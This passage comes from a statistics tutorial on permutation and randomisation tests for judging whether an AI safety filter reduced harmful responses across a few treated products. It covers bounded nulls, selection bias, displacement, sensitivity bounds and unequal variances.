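A one-sided test can support a claim about direction without either of these. The relevant hypothesis, which Caughey calls a *bounded null*, is that the filter did not lower harm in any product, though it may have raised harm in some by any amount. The one-sided rank-sum test is valid for this hypothesis too.

If the filter helped no product, then in any draw of the lottery each treated score is at least as high as it would have been without the filter, and the control scores are unchanged. With three treated products, the rank sum is 6 plus the number of treated–control pairs in which the control has the lower score. Raising treated scores can't reduce that number, so the rank sum is at least as high as a filter with no effect would have produced in the same draw. Without ties, the 220 rank sums in the reference set are the same in both cases, because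 they depend only on the numbers 1 to 12, so the p-value is also at least as high. A filter with no effect gives a p-value of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of draws, so a filter that helps no product can't do so in more than 5% either.

For example, suppose the filter's only effect had been to raise harm by 1 in the product that scored −1.9. Without the filter, that product would have scored −2.9, the treated products would have ranked 1, 2 and 3, and the p-value would have been 1/220 instead of 2/220.

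The argument also works for the mean difference, although the reference set changes with the scores. Extra harm in the treated products raises the mean difference for the actual assignment at least as much as for any other, because other assignments count some of that harm among the controls. The number of assignments with a mean difference as low as the actual one, or lower, can therefore rise but not fall.

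Since the argument uses only the effects on treated products, the company can conclude that the filter helped at least one of the three. This conclusion was also true whenever the one-sided test rejected in the example with six helped and six harmed products. The filter may still have harmed the other two treated products. To look for such harm, the company can run the test in the opposite direction, where a small p-value would show that the filter harmed at least one treated product. In the running example that p-value is 219/220, which gives no sign of harm but doesn't rule it out.

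The company can also put a lower bound on the largest improvement. The earlier confidence intervals required the effect to be the same for every product, but a one-sided interval doesn't, because the bounded null allows unequal effects. In the running example, for every amount below 1.4, the test rejects the hypothesis that the filter lowered no product's score by more than that amount. So, with 95% confidence, the filter lowered the score of at least one treated product by at least 1.4.

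### How many products the filter helped

To show that the filter helped at least two of the three treated products, the company has to reject the hypothesis that it helped at most one. Under this hypothesis, the filter could have improved one treated product by any amount. The analyst assumes the worst case, that this product had the best score, −4.1, and would have come last without the filter. Moving it to last place gives the treated products ranks of 1, 3 and 12. These sum to 16, so p = 66/220, or 0.30, and the company can't reject the hypothesis. Even if the treated products had taken the first three places, their adjusted ranks would have been 1, 2 and 12, with p = 53/220, or 0.24.

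The rank sum performs poorly here because one very poor rank outweighs two good ones. Caughey recommends *Stephenson statistics*, which count the groups of s deployments in which a treated one has the best score, and so give little weight to poor ranks. With groups of five, the p-value for "at most one" is 19/220, or 0.086. It would have been 10/220, or 0.045, if the treated products had taken the first three places. Three treated products among twelve are therefore barely enough to show that the filter helped two of them, and too few to show that it helped all three, because the smallest possible p-value for "at most two" is 55/220, or 0.25, with any statistic of this kind.

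Surprisingly, the company can learn more from the data about the controls. When few units are treated, Caughey suggests exchanging the roles of the two groups. Each of the twelve products has a score it would have had with the filter, and the lottery revealed three of these scores at random. The hypothesis to test is that the filter would have helped at most one of the nine controls. In the worst case, that control would have moved from behind the treated products to first place. The treated ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would then become 2, 3 and 5, with a sum of 10 and a p-value of 11/220, or exactly 0.05. The company can reject this hypothesis at the 5% level and conclude that the filter would have helped at least two of the controls.

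The table collects the one-sided rank-sum results for the running example.

| Hypothesis | p-value |
|---|---|
| The filter helped none of the three treated products | 2/220 = 0.009 |
| It lowered no treated product's score by more than 1 | 7/220 = 0.032 |
| It helped at most one treated product | 66/220 = 0.30 |
| It would have helped at most one of the nine controls | 11/220 = 0.05 |
| It would have helped at most two controls | 31/220 = 0.14 |

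The combined results for the two groups show that the filter helped or would have helped at least three of the twelve products. The confidence level for this claim is 90% rather than 95%, because the result for either group could be wrong.

Larger experiments can give more informative bounds. Caughey reanalysed a study of chromosome damage in people exposed to benzene. He matched 20 exposed people with 20 unexposed ones and assumed that exposure was random within the matched sample. With 90% confidence, benzene damaged, or would have damaged, the chromosomes of at least 15 of the 40 people.

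Such a bound can depend heavily on the choice of statistic, and picking the best statistic after seeing the results would make the test invalid. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, avoid this by combining several statistics. In the simplest version, the analyst keeps the smallest p-value and corrects for that choice, much as in the earlier example with three outcomes.

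Kim and colleagues applied their methods to an experiment in which 164 fourth-grade teachers took courses on teaching electric circuits and 69 did not. The outcome was the change in each teacher's score on a test of the subject. Treating the experiment as a single randomisation among all 233 teachers, they calculated 90% confidence lower bounds on the share of teachers the course had helped, or would have helped. Single Stephenson statistics gave bounds of 34%, 52%, 50% and 21% for groups of 2, 6, 10 and 30, and the combined test gave 50%.

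However, the experimenters had drawn lots separately within seven research sites. When Kim and colleagues analysed the data by site, their two combined tests gave bounds of 31% and 34%, and single statistics gave between 23% and 28%. Kim and colleagues emphasise the result that roughly half the teachers benefited, but the analysis that follows the actual lottery supports only "at least about a third". Part of the difference may arise because the two analyses used slightly different statistics. All these figures are lower bounds, so the true share could be much higher.

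### The effect this month and the effect to expect

So far, the effect on each product has been a fixed number, but it might depend on events during the month. Suppose a filter blocks one particular jailbreak, which circulates in one month out of four. In those months the filter prevents 8 harmful responses per 10,000 conversations, and in other months it prevents none. Its *expected effect* is a fall of 2 per 10,000, but its *realised effect* in any month is either a fall of 8 or no change.

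*On the Relationship between Prediction Intervals, Tests of Sharp Nulls and Inference* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2025) distinguishes the expected effect from the realised effect. With one treated product and one month of data, the company sees the filter either with the jailbreak circulating or without it, so it has little hope of estimating the expected effect. It may still be able to learn about the realised effect. The expected effect matters more for deciding whether to keep the filter next year, while the realised effect matters more for deciding whether the filter prevented harm in this rollout.

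A confidence interval for the realised effect needs an assumption that a fair lottery does not guarantee. One sufficient assumption is that the size of the effect is unrelated to how much harm would have occurred without the filter. This is plausible if the effect varies because some teams configure the filter better than others. It is less plausible if a jailbreak spreads in only one product, because the filter then has its largest effect when that product's harm would have been unusually high. A jailbreak that raises harm equally in every product is less of a problem, because the controls show the same rise.

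A *prediction interval* requires weaker assumptions. It is a range that contains the realised effect with a stated probability, averaged over everything that might have happened. In the earlier example, where the one treated product scored −8, inverting the test gave a 90% interval from −14.25 to −1.75. If a lottery picked the treated product, the procedure gives an interval that contains the filter's realised effect on that product at least 90% of the time, whether or not the effect is related to what would have happened anyway. Because this interval excludes zero, the company can also reject the sharp null at the 10% level.

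The guarantee holds only on average over large and small effects. Alvarez and Ferman give an example, adapted here to a filter. Suppose a product's change score without the filter would be a draw from a standard normal distribution, and the filter doubles it. The effect then equals the score the product would have had without the filter. The interval that extends 1.96 on either side of the observed score contains the effect 95% of the time, as it should. But it misses every effect larger than 1.96 in either direction and contains all the others. A company that checked the interval only after months with large changes would find it wrong much more than 5% of the time.

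Reading a test as evidence about the realised average effect is also safest when only one product was treated. Alvarez and Ferman's argument covers tests that depend on the treated products' effects only through their average, but with several treated products, a rank sum or an unequal-variance t-statistic also depends on how much those effects differ.

### What a failure to reject leaves open

Now suppose the treated products had scored −2.5, −0.6 and 0.3, with the same controls. They rank 1, 5 and 9, so p = 53/220, or 0.24, and the company can't reject the sharp null. Reporting that the filter had no effect would be wrong. If the effect is the same in every product, the two-sided confidence interval runs from −5.7 to 1.4, so the data are compatible with a large improvement, no change or a modest increase in harm. To conclude that the filter makes no important difference, the company would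 need an interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter.

With so few treated products, a test often fails to detect a filter that works. Suppose the twelve products would score from −5.5 to 5.5 in steps of 1 without the filter, and the filter lowers any product's score by 3.5, about one standard deviation. The one-sided rank-sum test then rejects at the 5% level in only 62 of the 220 possible draws. It fails to reject 72% of the time when the filter works this well, compared with 95% of the time when the filter does nothing.

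A failure to reject is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely with a useless filter as with this useful one. After that result, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise their probability that the filter is useless from 50% to 57%. Such a small increase is a poor reason to remove a filter, especially if it costs little and the harm is serious. If the test had rejected 95% of the time with a working filter, the same result would have raised the probability to 95%.

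Some sensible precautions make a failure to reject even less informative. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that researchers can run several tests with different assumptions and report the largest p-value, which controls the false-rejection rate if at least one test is valid. They warn that one very conservative test can leave the whole procedure with little power. A company that uses this approach should report each p-value separately, so readers can see whether every test gave a large p-value or only one that had little chance of rejecting.

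### Other labs, later models and rarer harms

The lottery decided which of twelve products got the filter during one month. It doesn't show how those products differ from products outside the draw, so extending a result to outside products requires a separate argument for why the filter should work there too. Even within one company, three treated products can be misleading about the rest, as in the case where the filter helped six products and harmed six.

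The effect of one safeguard can also vary between labs and between models. The system prompt that Mock and colleagues tested reduced failures far more in Grok 4.5 than in GPT-6.1 Sol, and more in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.6 Flash. Even a perfectly run trial on one of these models would have given a poor estimate of the effect on another. A small p-value doesn't help predict the effect on other models, because it doesn't measure how similar they are to the one tested.

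Rare harms raise a different difficulty. Suppose a catastrophic response occurs once in ten million conversations, and each of the three treated products has a million conversations a month. Without any filter, the three products would have no such response in 74% of months, so a month's results would usually be the same whether a filter prevented all of these responses or none.

The change score is mostly a count of common harms, and a filter may affect rare harms differently. It might block thousands of crude requests but do nothing to stop a patient attacker, or make a rare failure worse while the total falls. To learn about rare harms, the company has to measure them directly, for example by adding dangerous tasks to its fixed set of prompts.

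## When nobody drew lots

When a company chooses the products for its filter by judgement, the p-value depends on exchangeability. Liu and Xu have a similar requirement that, if the mitigation has no effect, the treated unit's outcome should be no harder to predict than any control's. They warn that using the same prediction rule for every unit doesn't guarantee this.

MacKinnon and colleagues add that if treatment isn't assigned at random, or treated clusters differ systematically from the controls, the reshuffled statistics don't show how the real one would vary by chance. The p-value can then be too small or too large, depending on why the company chose the products it treated. The cases below use a one-sided test for a fall in harm, so a false positive means crediting a filter that did nothing.

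### Adoption after a bad quarter

Companies often add a safeguard to a product because its harm has just risen. Part of such a rise is usually bad luck, which tends not to last, so harm would probably have fallen even without the safeguard. This *regression to the mean* raises the test's false-positive rate.

The simplest case has two products and two quarters, with all four harm scores drawn independently from the same normal distribution. After the first quarter, the company puts a useless filter in the product with the worse score. Let D₁ be the treated product's score minus the other's in the first quarter, which is positive because of how the company chose, and let D₂ be the same gap in the second quarter. The treated product improves more than the other whenever D₂ is below D₁. Half the time D₂ is negative, so it is below D₁. The other half of the time both gaps are positive and have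 the same distribution, so D₂ is smaller in half of those cases. The treated product therefore improves more with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the company had chosen the product by tossing a coin, the probability would have been 1/2.

The control also contributes to this. Zhang (2026), in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, gives the example of job training, which people often enter after their earnings fall. If earnings are independent from one year to the next, participants' earnings recover on average and non-participants' earnings fall, even if the training is useless. In the example with two products, the worse one starts 0.56 standard deviations above its long-run average and the better one starts 0.56 below. Even if the intervention has no effect, the treated product's change score is on average 1.13 standard deviations lower than the control's.

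Having more products to choose from makes the problem worse. If the company picks the worst of twenty products, a numerical calculation shows that this product will have the largest fall in harm about 35% of the time, even if the intervention does nothing. A test that rejects when the treated product ranks first therefore has a false-positive rate of about 35% instead of 5%.

The problem is milder when harm persists. If each product's scores in the two quarters have correlation r, the probability in the two-product case is

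1/2 + (1/π) arcsin √((1 − r)/2).

This gives 0.75 when r = 0, 0.67 when r = 0.5 and 0.59 when r = 0.85. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out when this kind of selection leaves a comparison of average changes unbiased. If managers may respond in any way to anything that happened before the rollout, the comparison is unbiased only if harm follows a *martingale*, apart from shifts common to all products. In a martingale, the best forecast of the next value is the current one, so a bad quarter's extra harm would be expected to last. When harm only partly persists, the bias depends on the gap between the groups before the rollout. For example, if the treated products start 10 harmful responses per 10,000 above the controls, and 70% of such a gap normally remains a quarter later, they will improve by 3 per 10,000 more than the controls even if the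 filter does nothing.

The company can reduce the bias by leaving the bad quarter out of the change score. If quarters are independent, the bad luck that prompted the rollout doesn't affect an earlier quarter, and the false-positive rate returns to 5%. If harm partly persists, the company can choose a baseline that is the same distance before the bad quarter as the outcome window is after it. The bad luck then affects both windows equally on average, provided harm rates behave the same way throughout.

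Zhang reanalysed American family-planning programmes and found that counties with higher recent fertility were more likely to get a programme. Regression to the mean alone would make a difference-in-differences estimate exaggerate the fall in fertility, but a method that allowed for this selection gave a larger estimate of the fall than difference-in-differences did. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its own estimate is too optimistic.

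### Matching on past harm

An analyst might try to make the groups comparable by picking controls whose past harm was close to the treated product's. This can introduce regression to the mean even if the company didn't react to a bad quarter. Illenberger, Small and Shaw (2019), in *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method*, simulated one treated unit and 40 controls, each with four measurements before the treatment date and four after. The treatment had no effect, but the treated unit's long-run average was five standard deviations above the controls'. With measurements independent over time, a two-sided permutation test at the 5% level gave these false-positive rates:

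| Comparison | False positives |
|---|---|
| All controls, unmatched | 5% |
| Control with the most similar trend | 6% |
| Control with the most similar levels | 29% |
| Weighted average of controls (synthetic control) | 40% |

Correlation over time reduced the problem, but at a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring periods the synthetic control still rejected 18% of the time.

Controls that resemble a high-harm product are mostly ordinary products whose harm is temporarily high by chance. When their harm falls back, the treated product seems to get worse by comparison, which hides the benefit of a filter that works. The bias is reversed for a product with unusually little harm, because its matched controls have had good luck and their harm then rises, making a useless filter appear to work.

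### The most careful labs adopt first

When the deployments are labs, those that already take safety most seriously may adopt a safeguard first. A constant difference in harm between labs cancels in the change score, but Roth and colleagues point out that influences that vary over time do not. In their example, Democratic-leaning American states were more likely to expand Medicaid and may also have faced different economic shocks. Similarly, a careful lab may hire more safety testers in the same quarter as it installs the filter. Its harm would then have fallen faster even without the filter, which makes false positives more common.

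False positives become rarer if the labs that received the filter were already careful and have little harm left to remove. Suppose harm falls by 20% everywhere for reasons unrelated to the filter. A lab with 2 harmful responses per 10,000 improves by 0.4, while one with 20 improves by 4. The careful labs improve least, so the test will hardly ever find that a useless filter worked, and it will often miss a filter that did work. Measuring change as a ratio would solve this particular problem, if the company had chosen that scale beforehand.

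Deployments can also differ in their exposure to a common influence. In Liu and Xu's simulations, difference-in-differences and synthetic control intervals missed the true effect too often when the treated unit was more exposed to a drifting influence than any control was. If a homework helper gets most of its misuse from a jailbreak that is falling out of use, its harm will fall faster than other products' harm, and the difference will look like an effect of the filter. If the jailbreak is spreading, false positives become rarer, but a filter that works may appear to have no effect.

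Choosing products because the filter seems likely to help them most does not by itself make false positives more common. Ghanem and colleagues show that average changes can still be compared fairly after this kind of selection if the expected benefits and costs are unrelated to how outcomes would have changed without the filter. That condition is hard to believe if managers expect the filter to help most where harm has just risen.

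### Upgrades and shocks within one lab

If an upgrade reaches only the treated products, the test can't separate its effect from the filter's, so the power figures in the earlier table are also the false-positive rates for a useless filter. With one treated product among twenty and normally distributed scores, a useless filter produces a significant result 23% of the time if the upgrade lowers harm by one standard deviation, and 56% of the time if it lowers harm by two. An upgrade that increases harm pushes the false-positive rate below 5% and can hide a real benefit.

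Shocks can also affect all of one lab's products. In a hypothetical case, four labs have three products each, and lab-wide shocks dominate the products' change scores. One lab installs a useless filter in all three of its products, and the analyst runs the rank-sum test over all 220 trios. If that lab has the best quarter, its products rank 1, 2 and 3 and p is 1/220. This happens one time in four, so the false-positive rate is 25%. This is pseudo-replication again, and shuffling the treatment label among the four labs would correct it, but p could then never be below 0.25.

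The same shocks reduce the test's false-positive rate to zero if the filter goes into one product at each of three labs. The best ranks the treated products can then get are 1, 4 and 7, which sum to 12, and the test rejects only when the sum is 10 or less.

### When harm moves or the controls copy

The mitigation can also change harm in the controls. Suppose three of twelve equally busy products get a filter, and attackers move from those three to the other nine. Harm falls by 3 in each treated product and rises by 1 in each control, so total harm is unchanged. The difference in average change is −4, which is larger than the fall in the treated products, and the test may well reject. The rejection would be correct only in that the filter changed some outcomes, and the company would be wrong to conclude that harm fell overall. Displacement makes this mistake more likely, and assigning the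 filter by a fair lottery doesn't prevent it.

A company can test for displacement directly, but the hypothesis that the filter has no effect on unprotected products does not specify what would have happened in the protected ones. The analyst can therefore fill in only some of the missing outcomes, and the draw determines which ones. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) describes an existing remedy, which is to restrict the test to a fixed set of *focal units* and a fixed set of assignments. For example, a company could pair each of six products with its closest substitute, keep the filter out of those six substitutes, and draw three of the original six by lot to receive it. The analyst then checks whether harm rose more in the substitutes of filtered products than in the other substitutes. With 20 possible draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

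When controls copy the filter, the test more often misses a filter that works. If three of the nine controls install it, and it lowers harm by 3 wherever it runs, the controls improve by 1 on average and the apparent effect shrinks from −3 to −2. False positives are no more common, because copying a useless filter changes nothing. Removing the copiers from the control group can raise the false-positive rate, however. If they copied after bad quarters of their own, the remaining controls are the ones that had good luck, and their harm will tend to rise.

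### Why a clean history is weak evidence

Analysts often check whether treated and control groups were already drifting apart before the rollout. Roth and colleagues show that passing this check can provide little reassurance. Suppose two groups drift apart at a steady rate, the treatment has no effect, and the drift is estimated equally precisely before and after the rollout. If the check detects the drift half the time, the main analysis also finds a spurious effect half the time, rather than the nominal 5%. They also cite simulations based on published economics papers, in which drifts that standard checks would miss half the time often caused biases as large as the estimated effects.

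With few deployments, the check may be unable to detect that treated and untreated products already differed. If only one of twelve products is treated, a permutation test on earlier quarters can't reject at the 5% level, however differently that product had been behaving.

### When a lottery picks an unusual product

Even a fair lottery can produce a misleading comparison. Suppose a company draws lots at the end of May to choose which of its twenty products gets the filter, and picks the homework helper, whose harm always falls more than any other product's when school ends. The helper ranks first, p is 0.05, and the test rejects whether or not the filter works. The false-positive rate over all possible draws is still 5%, because the lottery picks the helper one time in twenty and the test never rejects when it picks another product. But once the company knows which product it drew, the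 relevant false-positive rate is 100% if it drew the helper and zero otherwise.

*Assessing Inference Methods* (2019) gives a similar example with American states. If the treated state has fewer people than the controls, a common test rejects a true null hypothesis too often, even though it would have the correct size over all draws if every state were equally likely to be treated. (The cause there is that small states' averages vary more, a problem with its own remedies.)

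Statisticians have argued for decades about which false-rejection rate matters, and each side can appeal to Fisher. In *A conditional randomization test to account for covariate imbalance in randomized experiments*, Hennessy, Dasgupta and colleagues (2015) credit him with the principle that researchers should analyse an experiment the way they randomised it, which favours counting every possible draw. They also trace the opposite view to his idea of "relevant subsets", that we should compare the data only with hypothetical results that resemble them. Allan Birnbaum made the related argument in 1962 that if chance selects which of several experiments a researcher runs, the evidence should depend only on the experiment that took place.

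Alvarez and colleagues lean towards conditional inference, especially when an imbalance is likely to distort the test's size. The choice of whether to condition is harder to avoid when few deployments are treated. If some products serve schools and others don't, a single treated product must come from one group or the other, so every draw is unbalanced.

For conditional inference, the analyst can use a *conditional randomisation test*, which draws on the restricted reference sets described earlier. These keep only assignments in the same class as the actual one, such as those with the same number of consumer products. *Randomization Tests that Condition on Non-Categorical Covariate Balance* (2018) notes that such a test can be valid both within the class and over all draws, while the ordinary test is valid only over all draws. The analyst has to define the classes before seeing the outcomes,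 because otherwise they could choose classes that give a small p-value.

The next table shows how this affects the smallest possible p-value when three of twelve products get the filter and four of the twelve are consumer products.

| Treated products | Comparable assignments | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 consumer | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 consumer, 1 business | 48 | 0.021 |
| 1 consumer, 2 business | 112 | 0.009 |
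| 3 business | 56 | 0.018 |

If all three treated products are consumer products, the test can't reject at the 5% level. A conditional test can still have more power than the ordinary one when the class is large enough, because it compares the real result with ones that are more similar to it. The other option is to keep every assignment and adjust the statistic, for instance by subtracting each product's usual June change from its score.

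Without a lottery, the company has to defend the assumption that the homework helper is exchangeable with the products it is compared with. That is easier to believe of four other education products than of all nineteen. But with only five products to rank, the smallest possible p-value is 0.2.

### How unequal would the chances have to be?

The company can also keep all its deployments in the comparison and calculate how much selection it would take to overturn the result. If the probabilities of treatment are unequal but known, *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* recommends redrawing the assignments with those probabilities. With one treated deployment, the p-value is then the sum of the treatment probabilities of that deployment and every other deployment that did at least as well. Outside data can sometimes supply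 these probabilities. Lei and Sudijono give the example of earthquake studies, where seismologists can estimate each region's risk.

Companies will rarely know the probabilities, but they can put limits on them. In Lei and Sudijono's sensitivity analysis, each of the N deployments has a chance of treatment between 1/(ΓN) and Γ/N. Γ (gamma) is 1 for a fair lottery, and Γ = 2 allows chances between half and double the fair one. The analyst looks for the probabilities within these limits that make the p-value as large as possible. If the sole treated deployment ranks first, the p-value is just that deployment's own chance of treatment, so the worst case is

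p = Γ/N.

With 40 deployments and the treated one ranked first, the ordinary p-value is 1/40, or 0.025. At Γ = 2 the worst-case p-value is 2/40, or 0.05, so the finding is significant at the 5% level only up to Γ = 2. If the treated deployment ranks second, the worst-case p-value doubles to 2Γ/N.

| Deployments | Largest Γ if ranked first | Largest Γ if ranked second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | cannot reject |
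| 30 | 1.5 | cannot reject |
| 40 | 2 | 1 |
| 60 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.5 |

With twenty deployments, even the best possible result is significant only if the top-ranked deployment was no more likely than average to get the filter. Some analysts instead define Γ as the largest chance divided by the smallest. Under that definition, the worst-case p-value for a first-ranked deployment is Γ/(N − 1 + Γ), and the finding with 40 deployments stays significant up to a Γ of about 2.05. A report should state which definition it uses.

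A similar calculation works for several treated products. In the running example, the treated products ranked 1, 2 and 4 of twelve, with a p-value of 2/220. Suppose that managers chose them, that some products were more attractive choices than others, and that the chance of each trio was proportional to its members' attractiveness values multiplied together. In the worst case, the four products with the lowest change scores were all more attractive than the rest. The result stays significant at the 5% level until those four are about 2.7 times as attractive as the others.

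A Γ is easier to judge when it is translated into the chance of choosing a particular product. With 40 products, Γ = 2 means that the company had at most a 5% chance of picking the product that was about to improve most anyway, compared with 2.5% in a fair lottery. A company that chooses in reaction to a bad quarter easily exceeds such limits. Choosing the worse of two products with independent scores gives chances of 3/4 and 1/4, which requires Γ = 2, and choosing the worst of twenty requires a Γ of at least 7. Lei and Sudijono describe a finding about California's cigarette tax that survives up to a Γ of about 1.4 as robust to moderate confounding, but that would be little protection against selection based on a bad quarter.

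If the company can write down the rule that its managers followed, it can apply the rule to past quarters in which no product received a new safeguard. Suppose it does this for 20 quarters with 40 products, and in four of them the product that the rule selects then improves most. The chance that the selected product improves most without a safeguard is then about 20%, which requires a Γ of about 8, so the finding is not significant at the 5% level. Even if the selected product never improved most in 20 independent quarters, the true chance could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit). The company would need 59 such quarters to bring the limit down to 5%.

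Records can therefore show that a small Γ is wrong, but rarely that it is right, so the argument for a small Γ must also rest on how the company made its choice. Ghanem and colleagues recommend starting with what the decision-makers knew. If managers chose a product because its engineers were free that month, and had not looked at its harm figures, Γ is probably close to 1. If they chose it after a newspaper story about its failures, a limit of 2 is hard to defend.

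Events at the time of the rollout matter too. Roth and colleagues discuss a similar sensitivity analysis, which measures how large a difference in trends after treatment would overturn a result, relative to the largest difference before it. They would be reassured by a result that holds even at twice the earlier difference if the period was calm, but not if treatment began at the start of a recession much worse than anything in the data. Replacing a chatbot's base model in the month of the rollout could be a disruption of that kind. The Γ analysis concerns only which deployment got the filter, so no value of Γ allows for attackers who move to other products.

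## When deployments differ in how much they vary

A permutation test can be invalid even if the company chose which deployments to treat without regard to harm and every deployment had the same expected change. Exchangeability also requires the treated deployments to vary as much as the controls.

Suppose a company puts a useless filter in one of twenty products and concludes that it worked if that product has the lowest change score. All twenty scores are symmetric around the same mean. If they vary equally, the treated product ranks lowest one time in twenty. If the treated product's score varies far more than the others, it is almost always below all the controls or above all of them, with about equal probability, so the false-positive rate is close to 1/2. If the treated product's score hardly varies, it stays close to the mean and ranks lowest only when all 19 controls land above it,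 which has a probability of about 1/2¹⁹, or one in 524,000.

The next table gives the false-positive rates between these extremes for normally distributed scores.

| Treated product's standard deviation, as a multiple of the controls' | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 43% |

### Small products and large ones

Products usually differ in how much they vary because they differ in size. Suppose each product has about 10 harmful responses per 10,000 conversations, and its real rate changes from month to month with a standard deviation of 2. For a product with a million conversations a month, counting error adds almost nothing, and the change score has a standard deviation of 2.05. For a product with 10,000 conversations a month, the standard deviation is 4.9. The false-positive rate is about 23% if the company treats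 one small product and compares it with 19 large ones, but about 0.1% if it treats one large product and compares it with 19 small ones.

A test with a very low false-positive rate can also miss real effects. Suppose the treated product varies half as much as the controls, and the filter lowers its harm by two of the controls' standard deviations. The rank test detects this effect 60% of the time, but a test that used the true variances would detect it 98% of the time.

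MacKinnon and Webb (2020), in *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, simulated 40 clusters of 32 to 246 observations each. Their permutation test, which compared estimated effects, rejected a true null hypothesis at the intended rate when the treated clusters were chosen at random from all 40. It rejected too often when they were chosen from the ten smallest and too rarely when from the ten largest. The distortion was milder when observations within a cluster were more strongly correlated or clusters were larger, because both make sampling error a smaller part of the total variation.

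Treating more clusters, up to eight, made little difference. The reason is that the permutation test mixes the two groups' variances. With reasonably large groups, the true variance of the mean difference is

σ₁²/N1 + σ₀²/N0,

where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of treated and control scores. Shuffling the labels gives a reference distribution whose variance is approximately

σ₁²/N0 + σ₀²/N1.

The reference distribution's variance divides each group's variance by the other group's size. Suppose there are three treated products and nine controls, and the treated scores have twice the standard deviation of the control scores. If σ₀² is the control variance, the true variance of the difference in means is 1.44σ₀², but the reference distribution's variance is only 0.78σ₀². A nominal 5% test then rejects roughly 11% of the time when the intervention has no effect on the mean. The two formulas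 agree if the variances are equal or the groups are the same size, so an even split protects a company that can't be sure the variances are equal.

If a fair lottery chose the treated products, unequal variances don't affect the test's false-positive rate, averaged over all possible draws, under the sharp null hypothesis that the intervention had no effect on any product. They do matter if there was no lottery, if the company wants the right false-positive rate for the products it actually drew, or if it is testing whether the average effect is zero.

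### How many treated deployments a permutation test needs

Hagemann, in *Permutation Inference with a Finite Number of Heterogeneous Clusters*, asks how bad the problem can get. He assumes that all scores are independent, continuous and symmetric around a common mean, and that their distributions have the same shape but can differ in spread by any amount. He then considers the strictest permutation test that can ever reject, which does so only when the treated group is the most extreme arrangement possible. For a filter meant to reduce harm, the treated deployments must take all the lowest places. The worst-case size of this test is

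1 / 2^min(N1, N0).

The powers of two arise because the noise is symmetric, so each deployment is equally likely to be above or below the common mean, however far it is from that mean. If the deployment closest to the mean is a control, any treated deployment above the mean is also above that control. The test can then reject only if every treated deployment is below the mean, which has probability 1/2^N1. If the closest deployment is a treated one, the test can reject only if every control is above the mean, which has probability 1/2^N0. The overall probability of rejection therefore can't exceed the larger of these two. It approaches that limit as the smaller group becomes far noisier than the larger one.

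With three treated deployments, the worst-case false positive rate is 1/8, or 12.5%, so the test can't guarantee a rate of 10% or less, however many controls there are. In the example with three treated products among twelve, a useless filter would give a p-value of 1/220 one time in eight if the treated products were far noisier than the controls. The p-values of 1/220 and 2/220 in that example may therefore be weaker evidence than they looked.

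With four treated deployments and at least four controls, the worst-case false positive rate falls to 6.25%, which is low enough for a test at the 10% level. The table gives the smallest group sizes that work at each level.

| Deployments in the smaller group | Worst-case size | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | none at 10% or below |
| 4 | 6.25% | 10%, one-sided |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5%, one-sided |
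| 6 | 1.6% | 5%, two-sided |
| 7 | 0.8% | 1%, one-sided |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1%, two-sided |

With four or more deployments in each group, it may be safe to reject for a few other arrangements as well as the most extreme one. Hagemann calculated how many are safe when the scores are normally distributed, and published the results as adjusted levels. The analyst calculates the ordinary one-sided p-value from the mean difference and compares it with the adjusted level instead of α.

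| Treated and controls | Adjusted level for a 10% test | Adjusted level for a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.0428 | not possible |
| 4 and 8 | 0.0161 | not possible |
| 5 and 5 | 0.0595 | 0.0158 |
| 6 and 6 | 0.0660 | 0.0227 |
| 12 and 12 | 0.0953 | 0.0491 |

With four treated and four control deployments, there are 70 possible assignments, and 0.0428 is 3/70, truncated. The test therefore rejects only if the actual assignment is among the three most extreme, whereas an ordinary 10% test would reject for the seven most extreme. The adjustment almost disappears with twelve deployments in each group. But if the number treated stays at four, adding controls makes the adjustment stricter because the group sizes become more unequal.

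The adjusted levels also work for some distributions with heavier tails than the normal, including Student's t. Hagemann found these levels by a computer search over many combinations of variances. The search could have missed a worse combination, so the table of adjusted levels is less certain than the theorem. The test still requires equal means, so it doesn't help a company that installed its filter after a bad quarter.

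### Learning the treated variance from the controls

A company with one to three treated deployments needs a further assumption. In 2011, the economists Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber proposed a widely used method that estimates from the controls' residuals how far the treated deployment might have strayed by chance. Alvarez and colleagues show that a slightly modified version is exactly a permutation test. The method works with one treated deployment and needs 19 controls for a 5% test, but it assumes that treated and control errors have the same distribution. The false-positive rates in the earlier table therefore apply to it in full.

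Bruno Ferman and Cristine Pinto extended the method in 2019 to deployments of different sizes. The analyst uses the controls to estimate how variance depends on size, then rescales each control's residual to the spread expected at the treated deployment's size. In the earlier example, the treated product scored −8 and the nine controls scored from −5 to 5. If the treated product is small enough that its scores vary 2.4 times as much as the controls' scores, the control that scored −5 counts as −12, and the treated product ranks second of ten instead of first.

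Rescaling needs many controls because the analyst has to estimate how variance depends on size. It also assumes that measured features such as size account for all the differences in variance. A homework helper might vary more than a coding assistant of the same size because of school holidays, and a formula based only on size would miss this. The analyst also cannot tell from the controls whether the filter itself made the treated product's harm more or less variable.

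### Dividing by a standard error

As a different remedy, MacKinnon and Webb shuffled the labels as before but compared t-statistics instead of estimated effects. Dividing by the standard error should shrink the statistic when the treated clusters are noisy, but it can't do this with only one treated cluster, because the treated observations provide almost no information about their own cluster's variance. In their simulations of this case, the test tended to reject too often when the treated cluster was very small or very large and too rarely in between.

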